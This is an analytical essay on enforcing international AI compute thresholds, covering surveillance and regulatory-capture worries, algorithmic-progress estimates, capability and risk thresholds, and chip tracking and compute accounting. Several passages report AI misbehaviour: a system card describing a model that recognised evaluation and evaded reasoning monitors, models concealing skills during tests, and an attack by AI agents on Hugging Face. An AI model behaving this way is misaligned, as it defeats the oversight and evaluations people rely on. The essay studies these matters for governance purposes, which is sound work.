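To enforce a threshold, somebody must be able to find and stop a forbidden AI project anywhere in the world. Critics from different political camps worry about what else the people with that power could do. Some fear mass surveillance, and others expect the companies and countries already ahead to write the rules and stay ahead. Even MIRI's researchers admit that governments could abuse the system they propose.

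### What it would take to watch everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both the need for such a power and its dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most have been beneficial so far, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of glass and some metal, a few people would use one whatever the punishment. A government couldn't rely on deterrence and would have to catch all of them beforehand.

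Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world first gained much stronger powers of control. These could include policing so reliable that hardly anyone could commit a serious crime, and global governance strong enough to bind states even where their vital interests are at stake. He imagines a form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

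A despotic government could use the same system to prevent any rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to leave dissenters nowhere to hide. If a bad ideology took over a world government, its rulers might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Bostrom does not say whether the protection is worth these dangers. According to a summary of *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

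Bostrom ties the need for mass surveillance mainly to technologies that let one person or a small group kill on a huge scale, though critics often read him as calling for it in general. When the danger comes from rivalry between states, he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make it worse. Frontier AI is still mostly a rivalry problem, because only states and rich companies can afford the largest training runs. Enforcing a limit on those runs doesn't require watching private citizens. That would change if a small group could build a dangerous system on ordinary computers.

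### From data centres to home computers

The usual reply to the fear of surveillance is that inspectors would watch only large data centres. This is a good reply at first, but it gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues note that, because of algorithmic progress, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks threefold a year:

smallest cluster after t years = starting size ÷ 3ᵗ

The table shows this for two starting points, measured in H100-equivalents. The last column shows the result if a research ban slows progress to a tenth of its former pace.

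| Years | Starting at 10,000 chips | Starting at 16 chips | Starting at 16, with slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 123 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.02 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 6.6 |

If a good gaming computer has about a fifth of an H100's speed, an agreement that began at 16 chips would have to cover home computers after about four years. One that began with only the largest data centres would have to cover them after about ten. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. After another invention like it, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about two chips almost immediately.

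Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". Their proposed ban on research would help keep the limit from falling to the level of consumer computers. The ban would put far fewer people under surveillance than monitoring those computers would, but the researchers it covered would face much closer scrutiny.

An expiry date is another possible safeguard. If the agreement ended before the limit reached home computers, governments would have to decide openly whether to go further. But the date might arrive when dangerous AI had become cheap and nobody yet knew how to make it safe, and the officials who held the powers would decide whether to renew them. The system could also outlast the law. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system, once established, "would be difficult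 to dismantle". Bostrom also writes of "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk that exists even if nobody intends to turn the key. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might still be less dangerous than one improvised during a crisis.

He suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would each have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision. For example, an inspector might learn how many FLOP a data centre had used for training without seeing the code or the customers' data. This shared control seems workable for a few thousand large sites. If the system covered hundreds of millions of home computers, nobody could consider each search, so software would have to do most of the watching and the permissions would become a formality.

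### Protecting the companies already ahead

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this for over a year. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also objects to what he called on a podcast a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" (MRC Free Speech America, *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot*, 2026).

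The harm would occur only if the rules cost small developers more than they could bear, or let the leading companies decide what counts as safe. The rules could become too expensive for small developers without anyone planning it. A bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress treats models trained above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable when the threshold is a fixed number, because at the prices MIRI assumes, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP costs around ten million dollars, which a well-funded start-up can already afford.

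Amodei answers that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A rule that applies only to the most expensive models does burden the leaders most. But to keep it that way, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as the frontier moved up, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. If they lower it, Amodei's reply fails too, unless governments pay for smaller developers' audits.

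Karpf makes a similar accusation even though he wants stronger regulation than Sacks does. He writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it would have the government require of its competitors. He also doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent of it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If its backers pay the evaluators that much, the evaluators depend on them. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to act as a check on it.

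Public institutes would not depend on company money, but their staff would probably still be tempted by jobs at the companies. Inspectors from a rival country may be harder to capture, since a Chinese official at an American data centre is unlikely to hope for a job there. This gives the joint inspections in MIRI's draft an advantage over a purely national regulator.

A fixed ceiling would cost the leading companies far more than a licence would, so it would be strange for them to lobby for one. But it could still protect their position, because under MIRI's draft a company could keep selling access to a model it trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement, while a newcomer could train with no more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

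### Countries that may build and countries that may not

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires every other member to renounce nuclear weapons. An AI agreement led by the United States and China could divide the world in a similar way. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) writes that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), published in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, describes President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share reactors, medical isotopes and research training with other countries. It asks whether the Global South will get to own AI or "merely rent it".

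Whether the objection applies depends on what the agreement allows its leaders to do. If the ceiling bound the United States and China as tightly as everyone else, neither could build what it forbade to others, and in that respect the agreement would be fairer than the nuclear treaty. But the two would still start with the best models and most of the chips, and they would have vetoes on the Executive Council that smaller countries lacked. A scheme that licensed only American and Chinese laboratories to go above the threshold would be much more like the nuclear treaty.

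MIRI's draft offers members access to computing, which could be worth a lot to a country that could never afford its own frontier model. However, a country that relies on someone else's data centre can lose access in an unrelated dispute. The offer would be more convincing if the agreement guaranteed access and an independent body decided when to withdraw it.

Such benefits also become a weaker incentive as the threshold falls. At first a poor country would give up something it couldn't build anyway. Once the threshold covered smaller machines, the country would have to restrict its own universities and companies, and perhaps search people's homes. Bostrom applies this reasoning to an extreme case, a biological weapon that anyone could make. A state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would then be a "delinquent member of the international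 community", however well it governed itself otherwise.

### Putting the most powerful AI in a few hands

If the parties let a single joint project go above the threshold and it succeeded, its leaders might have a system that no other group could match. This danger doesn't arise while a ceiling applies to everyone.

Scher and colleagues reply that power is likely to become concentrated anyway. On the present course, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They think delay would give governments time to build better institutions, and they suggest that several countries share control, the law define the powers narrowly, and the authorities work in the open. Their estimate is a guess, and it assumes that the first superintelligence would give its owners an overwhelming advantage. If several companies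 reached that level within months of one another, power might stay more widely spread without an agreement than with one approved project.

Shared control works only if the parties want different things. The United States and China would probably watch each other closely for attempts to gain a secret advantage. They would have less reason to stop each other from using a joint project to keep everyone else weak, so countries outside the project would need some of the votes.

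Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that concentration also has technical drawbacks. When many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers have the deep access that some safety research needs. A licence could require approved projects to admit outside researchers, but it could not provide a different model to switch to if the shared one had a flaw.

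### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not rely on limiting access. They use the word *nonproliferation* for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences, and bans on models that anyone can download. Knowledge of how to build such models is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so they expect governments could maintain the limits only through "increasingly draconian measures". If a thief then leaked one model, or someone found a much cheaper way to train, a society that had relied on the limits would have few other defences.

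A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can control enriched uranium because it is physically hard to make, whereas downloadable AI models are only months behind the best ones. The paper challenges anyone who wants stronger powers to name a limit, and to say whether they would ban downloadable models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving abroad. MIRI's refusal to monitor home computers is one such limit, but an agreement with that limit would no longer work if dangerous AI could run on those computers.

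Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. The internet gave teenagers the means to bring down major websites, and society responded with better browsers and operating systems, rewards for people who reported flaws, and faster fixes, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor now want to use AI to search for flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. They would protect against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps when the attacker has never used AI.

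Scher and colleagues think resilience is worth having but not enough. An attack can be much cheaper than the defence against it, as may be true of biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get better AI before the defenders finish their repairs. The history of the internet is weak evidence against this view, because the early attacks were survivable and people could learn from them.

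The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI could become an adversary. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the risk might be zero and more research could show that it is. They expect companies to notice reckless behaviour in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is evidence against that expectation, though the damage was small, as one would expect in a fairly resilient world.

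Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme doesn't require anyone to settle this. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and stronger defences would help with or without a threshold, and would make an undetected violation less dangerous. They don't require anyone to search a home. But they need many agencies, companies and local governments to act. That is politically harder than restricting a few AI companies, and they concede that the American government has been bad at it.

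The main conflict is over downloadable models, which Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage because they spread power and give defenders better tools. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Governments could then stop new releases, but they couldn't recall models that people had already copied.

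## Whether the line can be drawn

Both designs, and most of the objections to them, assume that someone can tell which AI systems cross the threshold. A useful threshold has to catch the dangerous systems, leave most of the harmless ones alone, and keep doing both as methods change. Compute, capability and risk thresholds each fall short of at least one of these requirements.

| Kind of threshold | When a regulator can know the answer | What it takes to find out | Most likely mistake |
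|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | The number of chips, their speed and the running time | Dangerous models get under it as methods improve |
| Capability | After some or all of the training | Skilled testers with deep access to the model | The model can do more than it showed in the test |
| Risk | After testing | A forecast of what people and the model will do | The estimate is little better than a guess |

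### Why most proposals count FLOP

A government could instead judge a model by its design, its number of weights or its training data. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, considered these alternatives. Nobody has a standard measure of data quality or design quality. The number of weights is easier to state, but it mostly rises with training compute, which is easier to monitor.

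A regulator can also work out the FLOP count in advance and refuse permission before a dangerous model exists. The count is only indirectly linked to danger, though. More compute tends to make models more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but these are only patterns researchers have observed so far.

### Two thresholds already in law

The EU AI Act's Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. So the legal test is capability, and the FLOP count is a proxy for it.

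The EU began enforcing its rules for these models in August 2026. A few weeks earlier it had amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which lists late technical standards and unexpectedly high compliance costs among its main reasons. As of October 2025, the Commission hadn't requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025). The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass it within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it.

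The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. It also counts the computation used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

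SB 53 uses all three kinds of threshold. The FLOP count determines which models the law covers, and the large developers set their own capability thresholds. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify a probability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

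These laws show that legislators can agree on a numerical threshold. But a developer that crosses it mainly has to assess, report and publish, so the laws are weak evidence that governments would stick to a threshold that stopped a company from building its next model.

There are already arguments for both raising and lowering the EU's computing threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a 2025 statement that DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less computing, which suggests that the threshold may be too high.

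Both complaints can be right because people want the threshold to do two different things. If it is to cover only the largest models, it has to rise with them, by about fivefold a year on the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If it is to cover everything above a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. The threshold dates from 2023, and three years later the two aims give very different numbers:

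following the largest models: 10²⁵ × 5³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

following a fixed capability, if algorithms improve threefold a year: 10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The first threshold is more than three thousand times the second. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would have to use the lower threshold, which would cover more developers every year.

### How long a ceiling would last

A fixed ceiling permits more capable models each year. The time it takes to let through what once needed a larger run is:

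years = log(size of the larger run ÷ ceiling) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 times the compute allowed under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run at the ceiling could match the larger run after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3, or 2 ÷ 0.477).

A threefold yearly rate is a common assumption, but the real rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four earlier estimates and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This figure is less useful for a treaty because the source Tadepalli relies on most measures how much less computing a model needs to answer science questions at a given standard, whereas a ceiling restricts the computing used for training.

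Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, and adds that the guess might change from day to day.

Estimates vary so much partly because of how researchers make them. One method is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less computing than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried something similar and got results from 2-fold to 400-fold a year. It calls the method quite unreliable. The highest of the main estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also rests on lines of this kind.

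At the low end, Gundlach estimates about 1.6-fold a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held constant. That is probably too low for setting a ceiling, because a developer trying to get more out of a limited run would also improve the data, and Ho thinks better data has been important to progress so far.

The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly improvement | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁶ does now | Ceiling needed after three years to hold capability at today's 10²⁴ level |
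|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 6 × 10²² |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 4 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, then in three years a single H100 could do in about a month what the ceiling was meant to forbid. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would probably have to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

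A better-known figure measures the cost of using a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and price cuts also lower that cost, but neither changes how many FLOP a developer needs for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributed only about 3-fold to better algorithms after allowing for hardware and competition. Using 13 in the formula would make the ceiling appear to last 1.8 years instead of 4.2.

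### Whether a ceiling would slow its own erosion

One finding makes a ceiling look fairly promising. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older design it replaced. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the most important improvements help mainly in large runs, much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, which a ceiling would stop.

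Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a rough estimate of what this implies for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would double every 13 months instead of every 8, so a hundredfold gain would take 7.2 years instead of 4.4. Nearly all of the progress even at this slower rate comes from the transformer, so progress would be much slower still without another invention like it.

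A treaty shouldn't rely on this yet. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's ceiling, and left out better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers limited to a fixed amount of computing might find methods that make better and better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Capability that the count misses

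Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can have any model write many answers and keep the best. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It also lists an analysis of why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The European and Californian thresholds count only training compute, so letting a model think a hundred times longer adds nothing to the total.

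Barnett points out that if dangerous reasoning takes a lot of computing, it may be feasible only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching. That would help for a while, but *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the computing needed for highly capable reasoning will shrink too, so a limit based on today's amount would become outdated.

Developers could also get round the threshold by training a small model to copy a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model it copied, BERT, and took 3 per cent of the computing. If the same ratio held for a modern model, a run at MIRI's ceiling could produce a model nearly as capable as one that had taken about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One small, early model is weak evidence for that ratio. Still, a ceiling would make copying more attractive, because the strongest models from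 before the agreement would remain available to copy.

Negotiators could count the original model's FLOP towards the copy's total. This would be hard to enforce, since the internet is full of text written by AI and a developer may not know which models its data came from. Fine-tuning poses the same problem on a smaller scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it at typically less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the main training run, so even if a law counts it, as SB 53 does, it adds little to the model's total.

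### What a capability test can show

Evaluators usually test for a dangerous ability by dividing it into tasks whose results they can check. For hacking, they might have the model try to break into a series of practice computers. They give it tools and many attempts, and may retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses. Then they compare its results with what people can do.

The non-profit evaluator METR has one of the clearer measures. It timed skilled professionals on a set of software and research tasks, and it estimates how long a task can take them before a model succeeds only half the time. This *time horizon* has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the figures Tadepalli uses. A treaty could forbid models above a certain time horizon. But if American and Chinese testers got results that differed by a factor of two, they would disagree by more than four months about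 when a company had crossed the threshold. They would also have to agree on how reliably a model must succeed, because the same model has a shorter horizon at 80 per cent than at 50.

Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that does badly on a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer every biology question correctly and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

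However, a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make low scores less trustworthy, though they don't show that the model hid a dangerous ability. Righetti thought regulators could trust such scores, and a capability threshold depends on them to clear a model.

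Evaluators can train a copy of the model directly on the task, which may reveal an ability the model held back during testing. They can't do this for dangers nobody has thought of. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil therefore want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, whereas Righetti looks for tests that would persuade policymakers of danger.

### A threshold at recursive self-improvement

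Many people would like a threshold at the point where AI systems take over building their successors. In September 2026, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, called for pressure on AI companies to limit this kind of use immediately, in a statement listed on the institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self improvement risks* (2026) page. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify thresholds that governments and developers could act on, but the institute sees no consensus yet on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. It also expects self-improvement to arrive through many small gains in models, tools and the systems that connect them.

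Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of the company's acceleration, using internal data.

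Including expected progress has a clear advantage because a company that waits for proof may already have built the system it was worried about. But another company with the same models could honestly make a different forecast and carry on. Inspectors can check a forecast's assumptions, but they can't check whether it is true until the period it covers has passed. Under a treaty, a rival would have to trust the company's forecast or make its own.

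Tadepalli offers a more exact definition, based on whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. Two conditions would have to hold. AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or people would become the bottleneck. It would also have to get more research out of each unit of computing fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. For the second condition, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research effort, both on a logarithmic scale:

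0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Progress accelerates if the value is above 1, because each doubling of research effort yields more than enough progress to produce the next, and slows down if it is below 1. The central estimate is only just above 1, and varying efficiency alone across its range would put it anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of runaway progress.

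So even a precise definition still requires judgement. How fast algorithms will improve is uncertain, and that rate determines how long a ceiling lasts. It is also the biggest factor in whether self-improvement would become runaway.

### Putting a number on risk

A risk threshold is the soundest of the three in principle because it directly limits what people want to avoid. It applies whether the danger comes from a large model, a small one or a clever way of using either. It also lets governments compare AI with other hazards. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

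Nobody could establish a very low yearly probability of catastrophe for AI just by waiting to see what happens. If a type of system runs for a total of *n* years without a catastrophe, and the risk stays constant, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly probability is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 years of safe operation. A thousand copies could provide that in 30 years, but only if their failures were independent and nobody changed the model during that time.

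Aircraft engineers get round this by combining the failure rates of parts they know well. An AI risk estimate would have to combine much less familiar quantities, such as the chances that someone tries to misuse the AI, that the safeguards fail, that the AI's help is good enough, and that the attack works. Suppose that for each of these four, the highest plausible estimate is ten times the lowest. Multiplying them makes the highest overall estimate 10,000 times the lowest, so two honest experts could easily disagree about whether an AI exceeds any agreed limit.

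Some participants in the OECD discussion replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reason to start collecting the evidence, but reactors don't gain new abilities every few months. Even perfect risk estimates wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The participants said thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. A government that expects AI to cure diseases or win wars may accept a risk that its neighbour would share but finds intolerable.

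### Who would move the threshold

In Europe, the Commission can change the FLOP threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. It has had that power throughout the argument over whether 10²⁵ is outdated, so legal authority doesn't guarantee a quick revision. The National Law Review reports that California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes. A California Assembly analysis describes its role as guidance to the Legislature.

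An international agreement would need a faster way to update its threshold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a compute threshold would be ten times too high by the time of a yearly review. Reviews every two months would keep the error to about 1.5-fold. But if both the United States and China had to approve each reduction, either could block it by doing nothing.

Negotiators could write automatic reductions into the agreement, for example dividing the ceiling by three each year unless both governments agreed otherwise. Choosing the wrong rate would still do harm. If the right reduction were tenfold a year, the ceiling would be 37 times too high after three years. If it were 1.6-fold, the ceiling would by then be low enough to ban harmless work, though governments can correct that mistake more easily than they can recall a dangerous model.

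Better measurements could settle much of this. Tadepalli estimates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about runaway self-improvement, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs combined. Developers have much of the data and could share it with a public institute. Ho wants experiments that use much larger training runs and also cover better data and post-training. If such experiments found that efficiency less than doubles each year when the size of a run is fixed, it would take more than six and a half years before developers could train, within MIRI's ceiling, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If they found a tenfold annual gain, the ceiling would have little value without a ban on research.

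Capability tests need a different trial. Researchers could train some models to have a harmless skill and conceal it, mix them with ordinary models, and see whether evaluators from several countries could tell them apart. If the evaluators kept missing the hidden skill, no government should let a model past a threshold because of a low score. If they found it nearly every time, a capability threshold would look much more workable, although a model that had learned on its own to hide a skill might still be harder to detect.

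## Whether the line can be watched

A well-placed threshold achieves little if a party can cross it unnoticed. For a compute threshold, monitoring mostly means keeping track of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into tracking new chips, finding existing undeclared ones, and checking how declared chips are used. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerned declared chips, although they think the search for undeclared ones is the part most likely to fail.

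### Two training runs to catch

The difficulty depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. In training, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days therefore needs:

for 10²⁶ FLOP: 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips

for 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 320 chips

The table also shows the power each cluster would draw, at about a kilowatt per chip, and what happens if the developer can wait a year. The last column compares each cluster with the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, treating each chip as an H100.

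| Size of run | Time taken | H100s needed | Power | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 32 MW | 1 in 630 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | 7,900 | 8 MW | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 90 days | 320 | 0.3 MW | 1 in 63,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 year | 79 | 0.08 MW | 1 in 250,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, unless someone is deliberately hiding them. The larger run would therefore probably be visible if its developer were in a hurry. A patient developer could stay below 10 megawatts, but staff would have longer to talk and the project's methods would go out of date. The hardware for the smaller run would fit in four shipping containers.

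If the threshold is lowered a hundredfold, inspectors have to look for a cluster a hundred times smaller. Some kinds of monitoring are much less affected by this than others.

### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count at the few factories that make them. TSMC, which makes nearly all the processors, also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Inspectors could log each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working under a low threshold, because inspectors would track every chip separately and nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could halt its production. The records would include commercially sensitive information about who buys how many chips, but nothing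 about models or code.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for about 30 clusters of 32,000, or about 3,000 clusters of 320.

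Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. The data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked just for large ones and used only public information. An intelligence agency could presumably find more.

Smuggling is a more direct test of how well chips are being counted. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have reached China despite American export rules. That is a tenfold range, so nobody outside the trade seems to know the number with any precision. If one buyer had gathered even 100,000 in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The estimate doesn't show that anyone has done so, and the chips may be scattered among many owners. China could also declare them if it joined an agreement and its government knew where they were.

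Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know it stays where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method that governments could use immediately. Inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The host has to let foreign inspectors into the building but doesn't have to show them any code.

The more technical method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine. Existing chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this, so the method needs new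 chips or an extra processor beside each old one. The method would reveal only a rough location and would require no visits.

### Accounting for the declared chips

Most chips in a declared data centre will be doing permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that an operator's own reports of this work don't replace outside checks. In *compute accounting*, the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets inspectors test the register, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

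A site with 100,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 32 per cent of that, so the operator would have to falsify about a third of its records. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.3 per cent. Inspectors who check records at random, and want a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false record, need:

number of checks = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − share of false records)

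for 10²⁶ FLOP: about 8 checks

for 10²⁴ FLOP: about 930 checks

This assumes that every record covers the same amount of computing and that checking a false record always exposes it. The lower threshold requires over a hundred times as many checks, but computers could do most of the work. This part of monitoring could therefore still work at a low threshold if each check were reliable and required few resources.

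For a training run, a check could work like this:

1. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. Nobody can reconstruct the model from its fingerprint.
2. Inspectors later choose one interval at random. The operator can't change the record by then without changing the fingerprint.
3. The operator loads the saved copy, the code and the data into a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
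4. The cluster repeats the calculation for that interval and compares the result with the next fingerprint. Inspectors learn only whether the two match.

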